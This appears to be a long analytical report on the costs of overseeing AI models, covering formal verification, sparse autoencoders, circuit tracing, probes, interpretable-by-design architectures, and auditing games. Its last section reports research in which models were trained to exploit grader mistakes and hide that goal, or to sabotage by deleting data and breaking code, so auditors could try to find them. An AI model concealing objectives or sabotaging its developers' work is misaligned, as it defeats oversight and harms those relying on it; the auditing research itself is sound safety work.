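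AI has recently made proofs much easier to write. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing on a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. The models misused a standard command and cited theorems that did not exist. By July, Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a Coq library for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time (Kan, Kan and Ertel, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026). The harder ones can each take an expert hours or days. The model could try each theorem up to thirty times, and Coq reported the errors after each failure. However, people had already chosen the theorems to prove, and on seL4 much of the labor went into finding the right intermediate statements.

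*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a human-written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139, or about 7 cents a line. The seL4 team wrote about 165,000 lines in its 11 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that comes to about $13 a line, nearly 200 times as much. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the model started from a finished proof on a simpler subject and the $139 excludes the time people spent reviewing its work.

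Prices per line vary widely. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, produced about 130,000 lines from a topology textbook for about $100 in subscriptions, or less than a tenth of a cent per line. Subscription fees may not cover the compute that heavy users consume, and a proof can be long just because it is wordy.

The largest example is a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents finished it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* contrasts this with a mathematician's five-year grant for the same task. Anthropic gives no dollar cost for the internal model it used, but at Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, the output alone would have cost about $150,000.

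Even when a proof costs little, someone must first state precisely what it should prove. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes formalizing seven mathematics papers for about $1,200 in subscriptions, points out that no automatic check can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. The seL4 team could write its specification in about four person-months because the developers knew what the kernel was supposed to do. An auditor would have to turn a phrase such as "does not deceive its users" into a precise statement about billions of weights before any of these tools could help.

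Lower prices also don't change the exponent. If the exponent is 2, making systems 200 times larger cancels a 200-fold price cut.

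## What interpretability tools have cost to build and use

Formal proofs still cover only tiny networks, so the best evidence about current costs comes from tools labs have built for real language models. Google DeepMind has published the most detail on these costs, for its two Gemma Scope suites.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

The first suite used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models it fully mapped. Lieberum and colleagues placed autoencoders at three points in each of the model's 42 layers, so covering every point once takes 126 autoencoders. Two of the points were the outputs of a layer's main components: the attention heads, which move information between words, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. The third was the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

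The team trained one such set with 131,072 dictionary entries per autoencoder, on 8 billion tokens of text. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds for each batch of 4,096 tokens, so training one autoencoder would take about a day.

Moving the data was also a large engineering problem. Eight billion tokens of text fit on a laptop, but the model turns each token into a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations, at every layer. Storing the activations from a single point in the model took about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, which Lieberum and colleagues compare to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The team wanted to retrain autoencoders repeatedly with different settings, and it calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

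*Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, took about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first suite, and Google trained over 1 trillion parameters for it. It covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google saved some work by training the autoencoders for the chat versions starting from the finished ones for the base versions. Neither storage nor parameter count translates directly into a share of training compute, so the first suite is still better for estimating that share.

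### A formula for the ratio

An autoencoder that reads activations of width d and has a dictionary of M entries contains about 2dM parameters, half of them in the part that reads and half in the part that rebuilds. At the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, training it on T tokens costs

one autoencoder ≈ 12 × d × M × T operations.

A standard language model with L layers has about 12Ld² parameters, so training it on D tokens costs about 72Ld²D operations. With s autoencoders per layer, the oversight ratio relative to the final training run is

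ratio ≈ (s × L × 12dMT) / (72Ld²D) = (s/6) × (M/d) × (T/D).

The number of layers cancels out. For Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on about 8 trillion tokens, the values are s = 3, M = 131,072, d = 3,584 and T = 8 billion:

(3/6) × 36.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.018

One full set therefore takes about 2% as much compute as training the model. This estimate is slightly too high because 12Ld² gives Gemma 2 9B only 6.5 billion parameters. With the actual 9 billion, the figure is 1.3%.

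Most of the reported 15% went to training variants of the same autoencoders. The suite includes other dictionary sizes, up to about a million entries at selected layers, and autoencoders for the 2-billion-parameter model. By the same method of estimation, training every item in the release's list once would take about 2.7% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. But Lieberum and colleagues trained each item at several levels of sparsity and released over 2,000 autoencoders in all, more than four per item. That brings the total to roughly 12%, and trial runs could account for the rest. An auditor who wanted a single map and already knew which settings to use could build it with a small fraction of the compute used for the research.

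The formula also shows that, to keep the ratio from rising, the dictionary must grow no faster than the model's width and the autoencoders' training text no faster than the model's, unless slower growth in one makes up for faster growth in the other. The first condition is hard to meet because width grows slowly. Suppose a laboratory uses a hundred times as much training compute to increase both parameters and tokens tenfold. If the model gets deeper and wider in proportion, its width increases only about 2.2-fold. A dictionary that grew tenfold, in line with the parameters, would make the ratio 4.6 times as high and the scaling exponent about 1.3, assuming the autoencoders also trained on ten times as many tokens.

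Google's second suite, by contrast, uses the same two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, for every layer of all five models, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, although the largest model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. This keeps the dictionaries small relative to the larger models. But they probably map the 27-billion-parameter model less well than the 270-million-parameter one, because the larger model likely has more concepts to find.

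### Tools that span several layers

A model may build up one concept over several layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer then list parts of the concept several times, or miss it, and don't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Cross-layer transcoders address this by imitating the model's MLPs with a dictionary of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

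Each feature therefore needs a separate output pattern for every layer it writes to. In a 42-layer model, a feature in the first layer needs 42 patterns and a feature in the last layer needs one. There are 42 × 43 / 2 = 903 combinations of reading and writing layers, compared with 42 if every feature wrote only to its own layer. With a fixed number of features per layer, the compute grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

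Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, because only a hundred or so features are active on any one token. Sparse kernels are programs that skip the inactive features. If the total number of active features stays the same, the remaining work grows only with the number of layers each one writes to, which is why *Gemma Scope 2* reports roughly linear growth. All the parameters must still be stored, however, and their number grows with the square of the depth. Google had to split them across many chips, and it started training from finished single-layer tools to save time. Even so, it built full cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models. For the others, its multi-layer tools cover four layers.

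*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder without sparse kernels. For Gemma 2 9B, a transcoder with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours on one H100 chip. That is 1.6% of the model's training compute and would cost less than $12,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a transcoder with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1.2% of the model's training compute. The two estimates imply that the transcoder's compute grows as about the 1.1 power of the model's training compute, but this mostly reflects the settings that Ameisen and colleagues chose for each model, which were not meant to hold the quality of the explanation constant.

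### How much the dictionaries miss

The prices above are for autoencoders of a convenient size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) looked at how large an autoencoder would have to be to map a model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In the largest, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

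Those 12 million were not enough. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in text. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N live features was likely to include a concept that appeared more than once in N tokens, so capturing a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

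Training compute rises faster than dictionary size because rare concepts also require more text. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, a dictionary ten times as large needs ten times as many tokens, and the compute increases a hundredfold. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a somewhat slower increase in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). For models in the GPT-4 family, the number of tokens needed for an autoencoder to stop improving grew roughly as the 0.65 power of dictionary size. On that trend, a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times as much compute. They expect the trend to break eventually, because otherwise each feature would have almost no examples to learn from.

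A billion-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 9B would be about 7,600 times as large as the 131,072-entry ones. If these trends held at that size, training a full set at the OpenAI exponent would take tens of thousands of times as much compute as training the model. Sparse kernels would reduce that at most sixfold, because the autoencoder still has to check every entry to find which ones are active. The extrapolation goes far beyond any dictionary anyone has trained, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the job to be practical.

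Templeton and colleagues reached the same conclusion without giving a figure. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. "This won't be tenable", they wrote, and called for much more efficient algorithms. An auditor might not need a separate feature for everything, though. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. It is not known how much such combinations reduce the number of features an auditor needs.

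Gao and colleagues' results also show that reconstruction error (the fraction of variance unexplained) falls slowly as compute increases. They fitted a formula to the error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. With 32 features active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a dictionary of 1 million entries and 0.30 for one of 16 million, which takes almost a hundred times as much compute. Under the formula, the error never falls below 0.20 however large the dictionary gets, perhaps because some of the activation is noise that no short list of features can capture.

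OpenAI trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The autoencoder looked better on an older measure, which compares using the reconstruction with removing the activations, where it scored 98.2%.

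Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Using the same dictionary size for every model, as Google did, should therefore give a less accurate description of the larger ones.

The features in a dictionary may also be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. If the same were true of language models, each genuine feature would cost more than ten times what the dictionary's size suggests. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real data, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features for comparison.

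### What it costs to label a feature

If a person needed five minutes to work out what a feature means, labeling the 30 million features in the first Gemma Scope would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore leave most of the labeling to language models. A model reads passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't, and writes a description. To test the description, a model uses it to predict which of several other passages activate the feature.

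There are few published figures for what this costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the labeling model is as large as the model under study, with N parameters, and processes t tokens for each of F features. That takes 2NtF operations, compared with 6ND for training, so

labeling ratio ≈ tF / 3D.

At 5,000 tokens per feature, labeling 30 million features of a model trained on 8 trillion tokens would take about 0.6% as much compute as training the model. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, so it won't rise as long as the number of features grows no faster than the amount of training text.

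Checking the labels properly takes far more compute. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responded to "stop", because this covered every case in which the feature was active. But it also covered many cases in which the feature was inactive. Catching this kind of mistake requires applying the explanation to ordinary text and counting the false alarms, and rarer features require more text. With a million tokens per feature instead of 5,000, the formula gives 125% of training compute.

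Gao and colleagues called such checks with GPT-4 "extremely expensive" and used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of short word patterns with blanks. This method works for a feature tied to particular phrases, but not for one that responds to deception in general.

In practice, researchers mostly avoid the problem by labeling features only when they need them. Templeton and colleagues usually found the features relevant to a topic by running one or a few well-chosen prompts and seeing which features activated most strongly. The amount of labeling then depends on how many topics they investigate and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary, but features that none of the prompts activate stay unlabeled.

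### Tracing how features produce an answer

Even a complete, well-labeled dictionary of a model's concepts would not show how the model uses them. Circuit tracing is meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and work out how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the final answer. This produces a graph in which the points are features and the lines are their effects on each other.

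Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, using 30 million features. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

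Computing a graph requires roughly one backward pass through the model for every active feature. A 50-token prompt with a hundred active features per token would need about 5,000 passes. A prompt a hundred times as long would need a hundred times as many passes, each over a hundred times as much text, so the full graph would take about ten thousand times as much compute. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues limit the computation by following only the most influential features. Google's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using the 16,000-entry dictionaries for circuit work on large models, because the computation can grow very large with bigger dictionaries.

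The raw graph is also far too big to read, with up to millions of lines even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it automatically, which removes about 90% of the points but loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines typically remain. A researcher then has to group related features and test the resulting explanation with experiments.

Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits its tools found in a model took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt, successful or not, took three hours, one satisfying explanation would take 12 hours of skilled labor and cost about $1,200 at a salary of $200,000 a year. Current models often reason for thousands of words before they answer. At the same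 effort per word, each attempt to understand a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take hundreds of hours.

Those explanations were also partial. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model attends to them. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There are no comparable figures for models of different sizes, so the published work gives no scaling exponent for human effort per prompt. AI assistance may well have reduced the hours since 2025, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether the explanation is right.

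### Cheaper tools

A linear probe can answer many questions about a model without a dictionary. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and researchers tune the weights on labeled examples to predict a property such as whether a user intends harm. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers, while one of the 131,072-entry autoencoders has about 940 million. Nearly all the compute for training a probe goes into running the model on the examples. With 10,000 examples of 100 tokens each, that is about one 24-millionth of the model's training compute. A full set of autoencoders takes 1.3%, as much as about 300,000 probes. A trained probe adds almost no compute to running the model, so a company can leave it on all the time.

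Steering vectors take similarly little compute. Researchers average the model's activations for each of two contrasting groups of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and subtract one average from the other. Adding the result to the model's activations can shift its behavior, for example toward honesty.

The drawback of both is that someone has to choose the concept and collect examples of it. Templeton and colleagues argued that a dictionary is built once and yields millions of concepts, including ones nobody thought to look for. They also built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of these probes, and most of the probes did not steer the model as intended, even where the features did. But probes are least suited to working from so few examples, and Templeton and colleagues were not sure that the features'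 advantage would matter in practice.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders initially looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods achieved similar results. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent, and neither rules out that autoencoders are useful for something else.

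Newer tools describe activations in plain language, so they don't need a separate labeling step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. Excluding a preparatory stage, the training took about a seventh of the chip-hours estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, but most of the compute is spent later, each time the tool is used. According to a 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the describing model may make up the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor. An auditor would then have to confirm important descriptions by experiment, which adds work to every use.

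### Full or targeted understanding

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change direction. Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a wider shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. It still released Gemma Scope 2, hoping other researchers would find it useful.

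Probes detected harmful intent more accurately than autoencoders and would have been the better choice for that task even if autoencoders had cost nothing, so compute was not the main reason for this change. But the change greatly affects cost. The cost of a full map depends on how many concepts the model has, while the cost of targeted work depends on how many questions researchers ask. For a fixed list of questions, compute grows with the size of the model, which means it grows as roughly the 0.5 power of training compute if parameters and training tokens grow together. The labor of collecting examples need not grow.

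Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on autoencoders, defends the older goal against claims that it is dead in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match the model's behavior more rigorously. Some of that progress comes from training models to be sparse from the start. Gao's main argument for the extra effort is that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out why a model behaves strangely.

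The 2026 critique also faults targeted research for selecting tools that score well on a task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Interpretability tools have extra costs that simpler methods avoid, but researchers judge both by the same score. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position in between. It credits the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against real behavior but argues that both sides miss something.

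The tests that autoencoders lost were for properties researchers had already named. The best reason to want a full map of a model's concepts is to find dangers nobody has thought of, but the concepts missing from the maps built so far are mostly rare ones, and an unforeseen danger may well be among them. A laboratory that relies on targeted tools can keep its costs low only if the number of questions worth asking grows slowly as models become more capable, and nobody has measured that growth.

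## Models designed to be easier to understand

Autoencoders, probes and circuit tracing all start from a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. Chip companies faced a similar problem when testing finished chips, so they began adding circuitry whose only purpose is to make testing cheaper, a practice called design for testability.

### Scan chains

These tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire, in each chip produced. A chip stores values from one clock cycle to the next in small memory cells called flip-flops, and many tests only work when the flip-flops hold particular values. Setting those values can take a very long time if the tester can reach only the chip's outer pins. Suppose the tester wants to check the top bit of a 64-bit counter that goes up by one each cycle. Counting from zero until that bit changes takes 2⁶³ cycles, or 292 years at 1 GHz.

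A scan chain gives each flip-flop a second input and a switch, called a multiplexer, to choose between the two. In normal use, the flip-flop takes its value from the surrounding logic, and in test mode it takes its value from the flip-flop next to it, so that they all form one long line. The tester shifts in any values through one pin, lets the chip run normally for one cycle, and shifts the results out through another pin. Setting the counter now takes 64 cycles. Generating tests with software is also much easier, because the software can treat the logic between flip-flops as a circuit with no memory.

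In a common textbook estimate, a flip-flop is equivalent to ten gates and the added multiplexer to four. A design with 2 flip-flops for every 100 other gates then grows by 4 × 2 / (100 + 20), or about 7%, and one with 5 per 100 grows by about 13%. The multiplexer also adds roughly two gate delays to each path between flip-flops. If the slowest path passes through 40 gates, the chip runs about 5% slower unless designers leave that path out of the chain.

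So a modest addition to a product can make an otherwise impossible test easy. But scan chains provide access to a chip's internal values, and engineers already know what those values mean. Researchers with a model's weights can already read or overwrite any activation, but they don't know what the activations mean. The model's designers would have to build in that meaning, which is much harder than providing access. Scan chains also do little to reveal design mistakes. The faulty Pentiums would have passed a scan test because the factory had made them exactly as designed.

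### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has tried to build in the meaning. Its August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a module that sits between a model's last layer and its output. At that point an ordinary model has a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it multiplies by a table to give every possible token a score. The module first rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

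hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

For the first part, a small network gives each of 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", a strength between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies each concept's learned list of numbers by that concept's strength and adds up the results. During training, the developers compare the strengths with labels on the text so that each concept comes to match its name.

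The unknown part works the same way, but its roughly 100,000 concepts have no names. Training pushes them to capture whatever the known concepts leave out of the hidden state, and penalizes overlap between the two groups. The remainder is whatever both groups miss. Because the last step is only multiplication and addition, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each score.

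To measure the module's effect on scaling, Guide Labs trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. It tested both ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which fill in hidden words within a block of text. It concluded that the module causes a small fixed offset in scaling rather than a penalty that grows with compute.

For next-token models, the best achievable loss fell as the −0.060 power of compute without the module and as the −0.070 power with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The readable models appear to improve faster, but Guide Labs points out that the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, which handicaps the smallest models and makes the later improvement look too steep. Guide Labs doesn't claim that readable models would eventually predict text better than ordinary ones, as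 extrapolating the fits would imply. The sweeps are decent evidence against a rapidly growing penalty over this range, but they don't establish how large the penalty will be at the frontier.

Making up a fixed gap in loss would also take more compute at lower losses. If loss falls as the −0.060 power of compute, making up a gap of 0.02 takes about 12% more compute when the loss is 3, and about 18% more when the loss is 2.

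The module's size is less of a concern. It makes up 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Guide Labs projects that it will fall below 1% at frontier scale. The module grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. If depth and width increased in proportion to give a model a hundred times as many parameters, the module's share would fall to about 0.2%.

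This projection assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, although larger models probably use more concepts. The list could grow about 22-fold, to some 730,000 named concepts, and the module would still make up 4% of that larger model. If the list grew a hundredfold, as the parameters do, the module's share would rise to about 16%.

### Costs outside the headline

Developers also have to label the training text. Guide Labs had a language model with 24 billion parameters tag 44 million short passages, grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to apply those concepts to 1.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model has about 0.6 billion parameters, so a single pass over the text takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling-8B, the largest model with the module. If the 24-billion-parameter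 model processed 500 tokens per passage, including instructions and answers, tagging adds another 1.4%.

Labeling therefore takes about as much compute as the module itself, and together they add roughly 8%. The labels can be reused, and labeling takes a smaller share of the compute as models grow, provided the same small labeler remains good enough. It may not be good enough for subtle concepts. Another language model gave the labeler's choices an average score of 2.94, on a scale where 5 is best and 2 means that a concept is at least minimally present in a passage. The original tags had averaged 3.62.

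The list also reflects what people write about more than what an auditor would look for. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, while Guide Labs classes only 8 of the 33,732 labels as alignment-relevant. A danger missing from the list could show up only among the unknown concepts or in the remainder, and researchers would have to identify it afterwards, much as they do with autoencoder features.

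Guide Labs tracks understanding with four metrics, all of which improved with compute. It chose them to test whether the module works as designed, and training directly minimizes two of them. A third, concept contribution, measures how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder. Steerling-8B scores 88%, but this counts both named and unnamed concepts, so a model could score well even if most of its predictions passed through concepts nobody has identified.

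The fourth metric is the most informative because training does not target it directly. It measures how well the tokens that a concept promotes match the concept's name. A language model acting as judge gave Steerling-8B an average of 3.77 out of 5, close to the 3.87 that Guide Labs had extrapolated from smaller models.

The main training run also had problems that the small trials had not revealed. In the last third of the run, the known and unknown concepts began to encode overlapping information. Training on another 150 billion tokens with a revised penalty partly fixed this.

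Even a perfect score on all four metrics would leave most of the model unexplained. The module shows which concepts push the model toward a word, but not how the layers before it computed those concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that its guarantee does not extend to every neuron or attention head. If a model had learned to deceive, the computation behind the deception could be in the unexplained part.

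It is also hard to tell how much capability Steerling-8B lost because of the module, since comparisons with other models also reflect differences in data, compute and design. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on a different set, compared with 45.4 for five similar models. Steerling-8B took about a quarter as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, so the module remains untested at frontier scale. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that readable models are competitive, so a matched pair of larger models trained by somebody else would be especially valuable.

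### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI researchers went further and simplified the computation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

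The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it, freezing everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

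Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description would be.

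The team spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it studied closely, even though it had chosen them because they seemed simple. Circuit tracing on a production model took a similar amount of time, about 12 hours, to produce a satisfactory explanation of one prompt. The sparse circuit covers a whole task and goes down to individual weights, but the sparse model is far less capable than the production model. The sparse circuits also don't fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with varied real values instead of averages.

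Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, and an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else. The training method also still does much of the computation for the weights it sets to zero. Better software could reduce the multiple, but the researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

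They suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn which patterns to look for in larger models. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the current multiple of 100 to 1,000, a sparse model of the same ability would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is comparable to training a frontier model.

Later work has made the small models look more readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes the extra compute as substantial and says it remains hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

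Gao and colleagues also coupled a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a pair only on text relevant to one important behavior, such as deception, which would take much less compute than explaining everything the model does.

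### A middle option

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, whose cost falls between those of these two designs. Before each MLP, the model must rewrite its activations using a few patterns from a very large dictionary. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the MLP receives only the rewritten version, so it has no separate reconstruction error to use. A formula generates the patterns, so the model doesn't have to store them.

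Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. Most of the increase comes from needing more text. The ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that the ordinary model reached after 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. A smaller version, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as many tokens as its ordinary counterpart, so the ratio may fall as models grow. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger ordinary model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use.

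Researchers could change the model's answers by editing fewer features than with an autoencoder on an ordinary model. But on an automated test of how easy the features are to explain, the model scored 0.80, while two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89.

### When paying at training time is worthwhile

Suppose an ordinary model costs C to train, and a readable model of equal ability costs m times as much. Let U be the extra cost of running the readable model over its lifetime, S the saving each time somebody has to study it, and n the number of times that happens. The readable design is worth paying for if

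(m − 1) × C + U < n × S.

For a training run that would normally cost $100 million, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Largest model so far | Training cost multiple | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | about 1.08, plus any loss of ability | $8 million or more |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 | $700 million to $1.3 billion |
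| Weight-sparse model | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 | $9.9 billion to $99.9 billion |

Suppose the company will spend $300 million running the model. If the concept module adds 4% to that, U is $12 million and the total is $20 million. A company that audits ten versions of the model would need to save $2 million on each audit. If the module also raises the loss by 1%, making up for it would take about 18% more training compute, and the required saving would rise to almost $4 million per audit.

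One set of autoencoders for an ordinary model takes about 1.3% of its training compute, or $1.3 million here. If autoencoders of that quality are enough, the module can't save $2 million in compute per audit, though it might save labor. The case for a readable design is strongest when the standard of understanding is so high that studying an ordinary model would cost many times as much as training it. A dictionary with an entry for every rare concept might cost thousands of times as much, so even a weight-sparse model could be cheaper in theory. But no one has built a weight-sparse model large enough to show that it would meet such a standard, and a laboratory facing either cost would probably build a smaller model or settle for less understanding.

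The comparison can also change with scale. If the cost of studying an ordinary model has a scaling exponent b above 1, its share of training cost keeps rising, while the cost of a built-in module may stay near 8%. Starting from 1.3% for Gemma 2 9B, the two shares become equal when training compute has grown by a factor of

(8 / 1.3)^(1/(b − 1)).

With b = 1.3, roughly the exponent for autoencoders whose dictionaries grow in line with the model's parameters, that is about 430 times the compute of Gemma 2 9B, or 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which laboratories could reach soon. With b = 1.1, it is nearly 80 million times the compute of Gemma 2 9B.

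## Timed audits by people and by AI agents

Whether a readable model is worth building depends on how much effort each audit of an ordinary model takes. Researchers have measured part of that effort by deliberately training a fault into a model, then asking people or AI agents to find it. These exercises, called auditing games, are similar to fault injection in chip verification.

### People looking for planted faults

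In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit mistakes in the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The three successful teams could study the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the one with the least access.

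In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) put a time limit on the audit. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and trained three saboteurs that would, for example, delete data or break code when working for the company. Two harmless versions served as controls.

An AI tool called Petri tested all five models first. Anthropic built it to automate much of the work of constructing test environments and reading transcripts. A person gives Petri a short instruction describing a situation, and Petri invents the setting, plays the other parts, reacts to what the model does and scores the transcript. In this game, about 700 instructions produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits then had two hours to decide which models were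 saboteurs.

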